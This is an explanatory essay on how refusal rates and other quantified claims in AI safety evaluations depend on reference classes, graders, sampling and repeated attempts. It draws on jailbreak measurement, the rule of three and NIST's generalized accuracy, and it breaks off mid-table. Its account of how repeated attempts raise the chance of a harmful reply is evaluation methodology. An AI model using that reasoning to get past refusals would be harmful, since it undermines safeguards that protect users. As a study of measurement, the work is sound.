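# Defining reference classes for quantified claims in AI evaluation reports

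## What a claim such as "most prompts were refused" counts

Reports on tests of AI systems often contain sentences such as "most prompts were refused". This is a quantified claim, a statement of how many members of a set, or what share of them, have a property. That set is the claim's reference class, and the wording here leaves it open. "Most prompts" may mean most of the prompts in the testers' file, most of the harmful requests that users send to the product, or most of the prompts that anyone could write. Suppose the model refused 350 of the 500 prompts in the file. The claim is true on the first reading. It may well be false on the second, because users ask for things the testers did not think of, and ask for some things far more often than others. On the third, it is not obvious what "most" would mean, because the set of possible prompts has no limit.

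In an evaluation, testers give a model a set of items (prompts, questions or tasks) and record what it does. A benchmark is a fixed set of items that many testers run on many models so that they can compare the scores. The grader is the person or program that decides whether each reply is a refusal, a success or a failure. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated evaluations, in which a program, often another language model, grades the replies. Developers publish many of their own results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards.

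### What fixes the reference class

To know what a refusal figure counts, a reader needs the items and how the testers chose them, the models and their configurations, the number of attempts per item, the grader, and the date. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formalizes most of this for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with a harmful request by rewording the request or changing the model's settings. A response is written $R = L(P; \phi)$, where $L$ is the system, $P$ is the prompt, and $\phi$ is the configuration, which includes the developer's standing instructions and the amount of randomness in the replies. A judge $J$ takes the response and the prompt and returns 1 if the attack succeeded or 0 if it failed.

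They base the test on a "probabilistic threat model" with three components: the true criteria for success, a distribution over the harmful goals that matter, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The test file only approximates that distribution, and the judge only approximates the true criteria. They also use a rule called aggregation to combine several attempts at one goal into a single verdict. Their list omits the date of the test, but developers update hosted models without renaming them, so an undated figure may describe a model that no longer exists.

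An invented test shows how much each part matters. Testers write 300 plainly harmful prompts and 200 borderline ones. They send each prompt once, in March, to one model on its default settings, and a careful human reader grades the replies. The model refuses 285 of the harmful prompts and 65 of the borderline ones, for a total of 350 out of 500, or 70%. Each row below changes only one part.

| Part | Change | Refusals |
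|---|---|---|
| Items | The file has 100 harmful and 400 borderline prompts; the model refuses each kind at the same rate as before | 225 of 500 (45%) |
| Models | The testers add four models, which refuse 450, 240, 230 and 180 prompts | 1,450 of 2,500 (58%) |
| Configuration | A separate filter blocks 60 of the 150 prompts that the model had answered | 410 of 500 (82%) |
| Attempts | The testers send each prompt ten times and count it only if the model refuses every time | 300 of 500 (60%) |
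| Grader | A keyword program replaces the human reader and misses 70 politely worded refusals | 280 of 500 (56%) |
| Date | The testers repeat the run in September, after an update | 240 of 500 (48%) |

In the rows for items, attempts and grader, the model behaves as it did in the original test. The attempts row assumes that the model always refuses 300 of the prompts, refuses another 100 about half the time, and never refuses the remaining 100. If one refusal in ten attempts were enough to count a prompt as refused, the figure would be 80%. If the testers counted replies instead of prompts, it would stay at 70%. In the models row, most of the 2,500 replies are refusals, but three of the five models answered more than half of the prompts, so "most models refused most prompts" would be false.

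Strictly, the grader decides which replies count as refusals, not which replies are in the set. It belongs on the list anyway, because a percentage without it has no definite meaning. Chouldechova and colleagues work out the effect for attack success. If $\alpha$ is the true share of successful attacks, the share a judge reports will on average be

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

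where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. They imagine two systems that both fail on exactly half of the attacks, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge can still report 60% for one system and 46% for the other. Those figures arise if it catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on the first system, against 76% and 16% on the second. Something like this has happened in practice: Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose work they cite, noticed that their judges often mistook one model's particular style of safe answer for a harmful one, and rarely made that mistake on other models.

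The choice of items causes trouble in real tests too. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 "harmful" prompts meant to breach the usage policies of large AI providers. Without any jailbreak, the models they tested complied with between 31% and 52% of them. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that some were not clear violations. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case and clearly would not in two, and that the other seven were borderline. A model's refusal rate on this set therefore doesn't measure how often it refuses harmful requests.

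### Why ordinary speech gets away with it

Speakers often leave a set unstated without causing confusion. Someone in a kitchen who says "every bottle is empty" means every bottle in that kitchen. Philosophers of language call this quantifier domain restriction, because the situation restricts the set that a word like "every" ranges over. Jason Stanley and Zoltán Gendler Szabó proposed an account of how it works in a 2000 paper, reprinted in Stanley's *Language in Context* (2007).

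On their account, the noun carries a hidden variable, which they write as $f(i)$. The situation supplies an object $i$ and a function $f$ from objects to sets, and the noun stands for the overlap between its usual set and $f(i)$. If $i$ is the kitchen and $f$ maps a room to the things in it, "every bottle" means every bottle in the kitchen. If $i$ is a test file and $f$ maps a file to its contents, "most prompts" means most prompts in the file. If $i$ is a chat product and $f$ maps a product to the messages people send it, "most prompts" means most prompts that users send to that product.

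The main evidence for a variable is that the set can change within a single sentence. If John fails three Frenchmen in most of his classes, they need not be the same three, because each class has its own students. One fixed background set could not produce that reading. "On every benchmark, the model refused most prompts" has the same structure, since the prompts differ from one benchmark to the next. Stanley and Szabó attach the variable to the noun rather than to "every" or "most", partly because of pronouns. If someone says of a village that most people there regularly scream, and adds "they are crazy", "they" can refer to everyone in the village. This is easiest to explain if "people" already stood for the villagers.

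The variable explains where the set enters the sentence, but not which facts about a situation select one set over another. In the kitchen hardly anyone needs that explained, because the listener can see the bottles. The testers are in much the same position, with the file open in front of them. A stranger who reads the published report has never seen the file, and may have met the sentence in a news story, perhaps a year after the test. That reader will probably take "prompts" to mean whichever set matters to them. A hospital manager who is thinking of buying a chatbot will think of what patients might type. The sentence reads just as smoothly that way, so the manager gets no warning that the testers meant something else.

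### "All", "most" and "none" over a finite set

Once the set is known, the quantifier words have exact meanings. Logicians treat them as relations between two sets (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Generalized Quantifiers*, 2005). Let $A$ be the prompts in question and $B$ the things the model refused.

- "All $A$ are $B$" means that no member of $A$ lies outside $B$.
- "No $A$ are $B$" means that $A$ and $B$ have no member in common.
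- "Most $A$ are $B$" means $|A \cap B| > |A - B|$: more members of $A$ are in $B$ than are not.

For a file of 500 prompts, "all" therefore needs 500 refusals, "none" needs zero, and "most" needs at least 251. Nothing outside $A$ affects the result, so the model's refusals of other requests don't change whether the claim about the file is true. "All" and "most" mean the same thing whatever the sentence is about, so the ambiguity of "most prompts were refused" must come from the other words.

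To evaluate a claim about "most" prompts, or any percentage of them, one has to count within the set of prompts. "Every prompt was refused" can be restated as a claim about everything that exists, namely that if a thing is a prompt, the model refused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantifiers and Quantification* (2014) explains that this method fails for "most". "Most things are such that, if they are prompts, the model refused them" would be true even if the model refused no prompts, because most things are not prompts.

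The words also differ in whether a claim stays true when the set grows or shrinks. If the model refused all 500 prompts, it refused all of any smaller selection from them, and the same goes for "none". A claim with "some" stays true when the set grows, because a single refusal in the file is also a refusal in any larger collection that contains the file. A claim with "most" can become false either way. In the invented test, the model refused 70% of the whole file but only 65 of the 200 borderline prompts, so "most" is true of the file but false of the borderline prompts.

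If a formatting fault removes every chemistry prompt before the run, the set is empty, and "the model refused all the chemistry prompts" and "the model refused none of the chemistry prompts" are both true by the definition above. Aristotle took "all" to imply at least one case, and readers of a safety report surely do the same.

"Most" may also not mean just any majority. Denić and Szymanik's *Are most and more than half truth-conditionally equivalent?* reviews the evidence. A study of written texts by Solt found that writers very rarely use "most" for shares between 50% and 55%, and that its use peaks at 80% to 85%. In an experiment by Ramotowska and colleagues, people on average began to accept "most" at 53%, against 50% for "more than half". The small gap in the experiment and the large one in the texts suggest that "most" is seldom false at 54% but often misleading. If a model refused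 260 of 500 prompts, "most prompts were refused" is true by the textbook definition, but a reader may well picture something nearer 400.

Many sentences in reports, such as "the model refuses harmful requests" and "language models fail at diagnosis", have no quantifier. These are generic claims, general statements that do not indicate how many members of a group have a property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives a test for them. Someone asked how many ravens are black can answer "all" or "most", but "ravens are black" does not answer the question. No fixed percentage makes a generic true, either. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about 1% of ticks do, and reject "humans are right-handed" although more than 90% are. Similarly, someone might accept "the model leaks private data" because five of 500 replies leaked some. A count from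 a test file cannot settle whether such a sentence is true, and finding out how readers interpret it would take an experiment.

### Claims about the test and claims beyond it

Even when a report states the set, a figure can support different kinds of claim. Chouldechova and colleagues explain the difference through a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% of those on the standard one. Saying that the first rate is higher is a descriptive claim about the people in the trial. Saying that the treatment would help other patients is an inferential claim, because it uses the observed rates as estimates of an estimand, the exact quantity in a wider population that the researchers want to know. Calling the treatment superior is an evaluative claim, which goes further because side effects and cost might also matter.

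"The model refused 350 of the 500 prompts in our file" is a descriptive claim. It can be wrong if someone miscounted or misgraded, but it needs no assumption about any other prompt. "The model refuses about 70% of the harmful requests it receives" is inferential. Its target population is all the harmful requests the model receives, and the testers have to argue that their file resembles that population in what people ask and how often they ask it. "The model is safe" is evaluative, and depends on whether refusal is a good measure of safety. Most jailbreaking studies assume that it is, though Chouldechova and colleagues point out that researchers increasingly question the assumption. More precise measurement does not settle this question, because one can perfectly measure the rate of something unrelated to safety, such as replies that contain the word "hibiscus".

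Benchmark scores raise the same issue. AI 800-3, a report from the US standards agency NIST, explains how to estimate what it calls generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its expected performance on the wider population of questions from which those are supposed to come. The two may differ and require different calculations, according to ExecutiveGov. NIST tried its method with 22 models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond. A model's GPQA-Diamond score can support a claim about either kind of accuracy, but the margin of error depends on which claim the writer is making.

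Some findings do not need this step. Testers often attack a model only to learn whether a certain failure can happen, and one harmful reply proves that it can. They can report the failure without knowing how common such replies are, as long as they do not give a percentage.

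## From the tested prompts to all prompts: what logic and statistics require

Evaluators can calculate a percentage of the prompts in a file by counting. For a percentage of all possible prompts, they must also choose how much weight to give each prompt, because the prompts themselves don't determine the weights.

### Why a share of all prompts needs a weighting

A prompt is a string of characters, and for every string there is a longer one, so there are infinitely many possible prompts. They can't all be given the same weight, because the weights must add up to 100%. If each weight is zero, the total is zero, and if each is the same amount above zero, the total is infinite.

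The share of prompts a model refuses as a list of them grows can depend on the order of the list, so listing the prompts doesn't help. Suppose the model refuses infinitely many prompts and answers infinitely many. The share refused approaches 50% if the list alternates between the two kinds, and 90% if it includes nine refused prompts for every answered one, even though both lists eventually include every prompt.

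Real models limit prompt length, so the set of possible prompts is finite, but this hardly makes it more useful. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces can receive $10^{500}$ prompts of exactly 100 pieces, and almost all of them are gibberish. If every prompt is weighted equally, "most prompts were refused" would be a claim about how the model responds to gibberish.

The claim gets a meaning from a probability distribution $P$, which gives the chance that a request from the target population is any particular prompt $x$. If $r(x)$ is the chance that the model refuses $x$, the refusal rate is

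$$\theta_P = \sum_x P(x)\, r(x),$$

and "most" means that $\theta_P$ is above one half. In the invented test of the previous section, the model refused 95% of plainly harmful prompts and 32.5% of borderline ones. Suppose it also refuses 1% of ordinary requests. Its overall rate then depends on the mix:

| Population | Harmful | Borderline | Ordinary | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test file | 60% | 40% | 0% | 70% |
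| Messages that a filter has flagged for review | 30% | 50% | 20% | 45% |
| Production traffic, meaning the requests that real users send to the deployed product | 0.2% | 2% | 97.8% | 1.8% |

The model treats each kind of request the same way in every row, but "most prompts were refused" is true of the file, false of the flagged messages, and very far from true of the production traffic.

### One request belongs to many classes

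Choosing the distribution raises what philosophers of probability call the reference class problem. John Venn pointed out in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that any individual thing has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Hans Reichenbach, who held that a probability is a long-run frequency, concluded that one event can have a different probability for each class that contains it.

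Suppose a parent asks a hospital's chatbot how much paracetamol would harm a toddler. The underlying model refuses 2% of medical questions, 30% of questions about overdoses, 4% of messages sent to this chatbot and 1% of messages from parents. The parent's message belongs to all four classes. All four figures are correct, but none is obviously the chance that the model will refuse this parent.

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That would favor overdose questions over medical questions in general, but it doesn't settle the choice between overdose questions and messages from parents, since neither class contains the other. The testers could look at parents who ask about overdoses, but they may have only three such messages, and narrowing the class further soon leaves only the one they are trying to predict.

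Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects theories that base probabilities on symmetry, logic, physical tendencies or personal belief, as well as the frequency view, which many philosophers thought was the only one affected. Hájek adds that the versions of those theories that escape the problem leave it unclear why probabilities should guide anyone's actions. He proposes treating conditional probability as basic, so that a request has a probability of refusal only given some description of it. This removes the puzzle about which figure is the true one. It also suits evaluation reports, where "2%" is incomplete without a reference class such as "of medical questions". Hájek concedes that people must still decide which description to act on.

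The best guide to choosing a reference class is the decision people will use the figure to make. A hospital manager choosing a chatbot needs the rate over all the messages patients will send, and doesn't need to know the right probability for one parent. A designer writing a safety notice about overdoses needs the rate for overdose questions. An official who worries about poisoners needs the rate for people trying to cause harm, who will word their requests differently from parents.

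The manager's position is easier than the parent's. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* defends the related view that making many predictions at once eases the problem, and that statistical tools can then minimize it, though they cannot solve it for an individual case. An evaluator can also check whether a class hides differences that matter to the decision. If a fifth of the hospital's messages are in Turkish, and the model refuses 16% of those but only 1% of the rest, the overall rate is 4%. A manager who sees only the 4% will not know that the product works badly for Turkish speakers.

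### Why "all" and "none" are fragile

Claims with "all" or "none" don't depend on how prompts are weighted. If the model answers one harmful request, "the model refuses all harmful requests" is false, however rare that request is. But no finite number of refusals can establish the claim for an open-ended set of requests, because the model may still answer one that wasn't tested. The same is true of "the model never answers a harmful request", which is the same claim in negative form.

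A percentage is far less sensitive to a single failure than a claim that "none" of the requests fail. In a population of ten million requests, one failure makes that claim false but adds only 0.00001 percentage points to the failure rate.

The difficulty remains even for a single prompt if the model's replies vary. A model that has refused a prompt 128 times might still answer it once in ten thousand attempts. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, shows that repeated runs give a useful lower limit on the share of problems a model can ever solve, because a problem it has solved once is solvable. The upper limit stays close to 100%, because each unsolved problem may still have a small chance of success.

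Testers can prove a universal claim if they restrict it to a set they can check completely. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. Sampling could miss an isolated mistake below that size, so the method requires checking every problem. The result still depends on how the testers phrase the instruction. Across five wordings, the horizon of Qwen2.5-14B, an older open model from Alibaba, ranged from 26 to 43, while that of a smaller model in the same family stayed at 21 or 22. For safety-critical uses, the paper recommends trying several wordings and taking the lowest value.

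Knowing how a system works can also support a claim of "none". If a program deletes every reply that contains a digit before the user sees it, no prompt will make the product show users a digit. An engineer establishes this by reading and testing the program, and sending the model more prompts would add very little.

### The rule of three

When testers see no failures, they can still put a limit on the failure rate if the prompts were random draws from the target population. Let $p$ be the true rate. The chance that one draw produces no failure is $1-p$, and the chance that $n$ independent draws produce none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance equal to 5%:

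$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For small $p$, the natural logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$, and that of 0.05 is about $-3$, so the equation becomes $np \approx 3$, or $p \approx 3/n$. With 300 draws, the exact bound is 0.99%, and the approximation gives 1%. The 95% describes the method's reliability. If the true rate were 1% or more, a clean run of 300 would happen less than 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that the true rate is below 1%, which would require a starting assumption about how likely different rates are.

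Doctors have used this "rule of three" for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. Drug researchers use it too, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its discussion in the medical literature back to 1975. That review also warns that the bound can be well above the true frequency of a side effect. The bound depends on the size of the trial as well as the safety of the drug, so a trial in which none of 30 people had the side effect gives a bound of nearly 10% even if the drug is harmless.

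Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same calculation to safety tests of AI models. The table includes the sizes of two test sets that Kaur examines, AdvBench (520 harmful requests) and a subset of SafetyBench (2,100 questions). The table's last column multiplies the bound by ten million requests.

| Random draws, no failures | 95% upper bound | The same rate at ten million requests |
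|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950,000 failures |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99,000 failures |
| 520 | 0.57% | 57,000 failures |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 14,000 failures |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 failures |

A perfect score on 300 prompts is thus compatible with about 100,000 failures in ten million requests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same calculation, multiplying the number of requests by the failure rate to get the expected number of failures. The count also depends on what "failure" includes. The paper compares a strict definition, counting only harmful replies, with wider ones that add other non-refusals and gibberish.

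But 100,000 is an upper limit, not a forecast, since the clean run is just as compatible with no failures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions that upper bounds can mislead people who use them in further calculations. For example, a buyer who compares the bounds for two equally safe models, one tested on 300 prompts and the other on 3,000, might conclude that the first is ten times as dangerous.

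A forecast requires an assumption about how plausible each failure rate was before the test. If all rates were equally plausible, the average estimate after 300 draws without a failure is 0.33%, or 33,000 failures in ten million requests. The Jeffreys prior, another standard "uninformative" assumption, gives 0.17%, or about 17,000. The same test supports both forecasts, so a careful writer would report the bound and state any assumption behind a narrower estimate.

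Kaur also shows that a clean run can be strong evidence. A clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if a model's failure rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%. Even a run with one failure would favor the lower rate, because a rate of 1% would produce about five on average. But a clean run provides little evidence about rarer failures, since it is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%.

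### What "random draw" has to mean

All these figures depend on independent draws from the right population. Test files often contain groups of similar prompts, which testers make by filling in a template or rewording a request. If the model refuses one prompt in a group, it will probably refuse the others, so ten prompts carry less information than ten unrelated ones. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by

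$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the rule of three gives a bound of roughly 1.9%. Kaur describes the substitution as a rough first approximation.

On some benchmarks, taking groups of related questions into account greatly increases the standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate may be off by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that it roughly tripled on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. It almost doubled on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, but rose by only about a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test.

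The bound also depends on the grader. If the grader misses a fifth of real failures, 300 prompts with no detected failures give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1.24%. If the grader misses every failure of some kind, testing more prompts will not reveal those failures.

The most serious problem arises when the test prompts come from a different population than the one in the claim. A test run with no failures limits the failure rate under the distribution of test prompts. Kaur points out that it sets no limit under the distribution of real requests, because the failures may all occur on kinds of prompts that the test almost never includes and users send constantly. A test in English, for instance, sets no limit on the failure rate in Turkish.

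Testers can fill the gap with an assumption that links the two distributions. If no prompt is more than $c$ times as likely in real use as in the test, then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[h] \le c\,\mathbb{E}_Q[h].$$

With $c=5$, 300 test prompts without a failure limit the real failure rate to about 5%. This is a much weaker result, but it makes the testers' assumption explicit. If the test leaves out some kind of request entirely, no finite value of $c$ is large enough.

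### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The same issue affects tests that do produce failures. Suppose a deterministic model, which always gives the same reply to the same prompt, refuses 160 of 200 prompts. Its refusal rate on those prompts is exactly 80%, with no margin of error, because testing them again would produce the same 160 refusals.

Now suppose the 200 prompts are a random sample from a large population. Another sample would contain different prompts, and the model might refuse 152 or 167 of them. The standard error is

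$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 0.028,$$

or 2.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 74.5% to 85.5%. The model's replies are no less predictable than before. All the uncertainty comes from not knowing how it would reply to the prompts outside the sample.

This distinction is at the center of *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), the report that NIST published in February 2026 as AI 800-3. To write its benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in symbols, let $p_i$ be the chance that a model answers item $i$ correctly, let $N$ be the number of items, and let $G$ be the population of items. Then

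$$A_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad A_{\text{generalized}} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim G}[\,p_i\,].$$

The average score on the benchmark can serve as an estimate of either quantity, but the margins of error differ. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the variance (the square of the standard error) for both readings, with $R$ attempts at each item:

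$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{\mu_w}{NR}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_{\text{generalized}} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right).$$

Here $\mu_w$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which measures how much the model's results vary when it repeats an item, and $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much $p_i$ differs between items. If a refusal counts as a success, the deterministic model has a $\mu_w$ of zero and a $\sigma_b^2$ of 0.16. The formulas give standard errors of 0 and 2.8 points, as before.

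A second model might refuse each prompt with 80% probability. For this model $\sigma_b^2$ is zero and $\mu_w$ is 0.16, so with one attempt per prompt both standard errors are 2.8 points. It could also refuse 160 of 200 prompts. Testers can't distinguish the two models with a single run, so they need repeated attempts to calculate the margin of error for the fixed set.

Zhou and colleagues measured both kinds of variation by running 16 models five times on each of 99 problems from the programming site LeetCode. On average, a model passed every run or failed every run on about 80% of the problems. Treating each model's 495 runs as independent therefore gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed 99. With correctly calculated intervals for new problems, the researchers could not separate 12 of the 15 neighboring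 pairs of models on their leaderboard. Even unlimited reruns would narrow the interval for the median model by only 14%.

NIST found the same pattern when it tested 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, which contains hard science questions; BIG-Bench Hard, which contains reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, which tests knowledge in several languages. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, explains that on GPQA-Diamond the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they allow for the choice of questions. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In each of these pairs, one model did better on the benchmark's questions by more than random variation in answers would explain, but the gap could still have come from the choice of questions.

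*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a simple example of how this happens. Two deterministic models answer 100 true-or-false questions. One gets a random 50 right, and the other a random 52. The second model is better on those questions, and would be again if the test were rerun. But a score from random selection typically varies by about five questions, so the gap of two is almost no evidence of which model would do better on the next hundred.

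The gap needed to separate two models can be smaller than their individual intervals suggest. If both models find the same questions hard, an unlucky selection lowers both scores, and much of the effect cancels out:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

HumanEval, for example, has 164 programming questions. Wang calculates that a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points if the analyst treats the two scores as unrelated. Comparing the models question by question and averaging repeated answers reduces this to between two and four points. This also explains why Wang usually finds more variation from repeated answers than from the choice of questions, while Zhou and colleagues find the opposite. Wang measures the difference between two models, whereas Zhou and colleagues' main calculation is for one model's score.

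### How a mixed model estimates the wider figure

Keller and colleagues also estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical model that treats the difficulty of each question as a random draw. In a simple version, the chance that language model $j$ answers item $i$ correctly on attempt $r$ follows

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(Y_{ijr}=1)}{1-\Pr(Y_{ijr}=1)} = \alpha_j + b_i, \qquad b_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

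The number $\alpha_j$ is the language model's ability, and $b_i$ is how easy the item is. "Mixed" means that each language model has a fixed number and each item has a random one. To get generalized accuracy, the analyst averages the chance of success over the bell curve of $b_i$. Using the chance of success on an item of average difficulty would give the wrong figure. If $\alpha_j$ and $\sigma$ are both 2, that chance is 88%, but the average over all items is about 78%.

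The method can give narrower intervals because it uses results from all 22 language models to estimate how difficulty varies, but it requires more assumptions. The simple version works well only if item difficulties roughly follow a bell curve and the same items tend to be hard for the different language models. In NIST's tests, the mixed model gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to the ordinary average, with narrower intervals. NIST adds that mixed models also provide some ways to check their assumptions.

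The difficulty estimates show that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions were hard for the models, so the labels are weak grounds for generalizing to "graduate-level questions".

Two tasks can have similar average scores but different sources of variation. For example, a set of models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which involves judging whether arguments are valid. Compared with "Formal Fallacies", the models were more consistent on each penguin question but varied more from one question to another. The penguin score would therefore tend to change more with a new set of questions and less with a rerun of the same ones.

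NIST describes mixed models as uncommon in AI evaluation, but other researchers have begun to use them. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) includes a separate random term for each prompt, so that repeated answers to one prompt do not count as independent evidence. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses a simpler linear version to compare models' scores in chatbots with their scores through the APIs that testers normally use. It estimates a variance of 0.040 between questions and 0.004 between systems, so in that study whether an answer was correct depended far more on the question than on which system answered it.

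### Are hand-picked items a random draw from anything?

The wider interval for the 200 prompts assumes that they were drawn at random from a larger population, which is rarely literally true. Testers usually write their prompts, collect them from colleagues or take them from older benchmarks, and drop the ones that seem dull or badly worded. Miller makes the usual assumption explicit and describes the population as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". Statisticians call this a superpopulation.

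The main argument for the assumption is that most readers want to know how a model performs beyond the questions in the file. Miller uses the assumption to infer underlying skill from the score on particular questions. Wang argues that analysts who ignore the variation caused by the choice of questions will mistake chance differences for real ones, as with the scores of 50 and 52. Reporting 80% with no margin of error is correct for the deterministic model on its 200 prompts, but many readers will take it as a very precise estimate of performance on a wider set of prompts.

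Sometimes only the fixed set matters. Wang mentions a driving test with published questions, and famous open problems that people want solved for their own sake. Ye adds reports of performance on a published benchmark and comparisons of two models on the same problems. But Ye considers the superpopulation the usual target for questions such as whether a training method narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

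One objection to treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample is that the population may have no definition apart from the sample. If it is defined only as "whatever these questions are a random draw from", nobody can draw a second sample to check the confidence interval. A more defensible definition is the set of questions that the same people would have produced by the same procedure, because an independent team could at least try to repeat that procedure. But a hospital manager may have little interest in this population, since patients don't write their messages the way a benchmark team writes questions.

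Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their own sample isn't a random draw from a larger group. They took the most recent public LeetCode problems that did not require a subscription. Their sample includes almost all of the nearest population they can define, which is the set of such problems released in that period. They call the superpopulation reading an idealization and report the fixed-benchmark reading next to it.

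Kaur provides some evidence on how far safety benchmarks are from ordinary use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another collection of harmful requests, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from the public dataset LMSYS-Chat-1M. Prompts in the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as they were from the queries, which makes it hard to regard both as random samples of one population of harmful prompts. Kaur acknowledges that the dataset mostly shows ordinary use, and that an adversarial benchmark could be far from that while closely resembling real attacks.

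Adding more prompts does not correct a biased selection. If the testers write 2,000 prompts in the same style and the deterministic model again refuses 80%, the interval narrows to between 78.2% and 81.8%. But if the model refuses only 45% of the messages that the claim is about, the larger test has only made the wrong figure look more precise. The interval accounts for random variation in sampling, but not for bias in how the testers chose the prompts.

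This makes the superpopulation interval useful mainly as a minimum allowance for uncertainty when a claim goes beyond the tested set. It is not a strict minimum, because testers who deliberately spread their prompts across the important categories may do better than a random sample of the same size. But they would have to show separately that the spread matches the target population, since the standard error formula does not measure this.

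Testers can sometimes make the premise true. A company with access to its own logs can draw 200 requests at random from last month's traffic, and the interval from 74.5% to 85.5% then applies to last month's requests. If harmful requests are too rare for this to work, the testers can measure the refusal rate in each category and weight the results by how common the categories are in the logs, as in the table of three populations above. The prompts in each category still have to resemble what users send in that category. A claim about next month also requires the assumption that users will keep making similar requests.

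## Experiments on how attempts are counted

To report a refusal rate, testers must decide not only which requests it covers but also how to count repeated attempts at the same request. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. "The model refused the prompt" can mean that it refused the one time the testers asked, that it refuses on average, or that it refused every time. A claim that a model refused most prompts therefore also needs a quantifier over attempts, which writers usually omit. In the invented test described earlier, the same replies gave a refusal rate of 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on how the testers combined ten attempts.

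For *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, at four levels of randomness. A grading model labeled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts got more than one label. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply agreed with the verdict from the repeated runs 92.5% of the time, so a tester who sent each prompt only once would have recorded the wrong verdict for about one prompt in 13.

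The unstable prompts clustered in certain subjects. On Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the requests about copyrighted material had fewer than 16 of 20 replies in agreement, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Between 5% and 12% of prompts changed label even with randomness turned off, which Larsen attributes partly to the hardware and partly to inconsistent grading. Leading models are far larger than these four, so the percentages may not carry over to them. The 18% to 28% figure also depends on using 20 runs, because a prompt's label could change in any additional run.

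### How repetition raises a small rate

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt at a particular prompt gets a harmful reply. As in the rule of three, the chance that $K$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^K$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$S_K = 1-(1-p)^K.$$

If a model refuses a request 99% of the time ($p = 0.01$), the chance that it complies at least once is $1 - 0.99^{15}$, or about 14%, in 15 attempts and about 98% in 392 attempts.

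The formula holds for a single prompt, but applying it to an average over prompts can give badly wrong results. The three invented models below each fail on 1% of single attempts.

| How the failures are spread | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt works 1% of the time | 1% | 14% | 98% |
| Half of the prompts work 2% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 13% | 50% |
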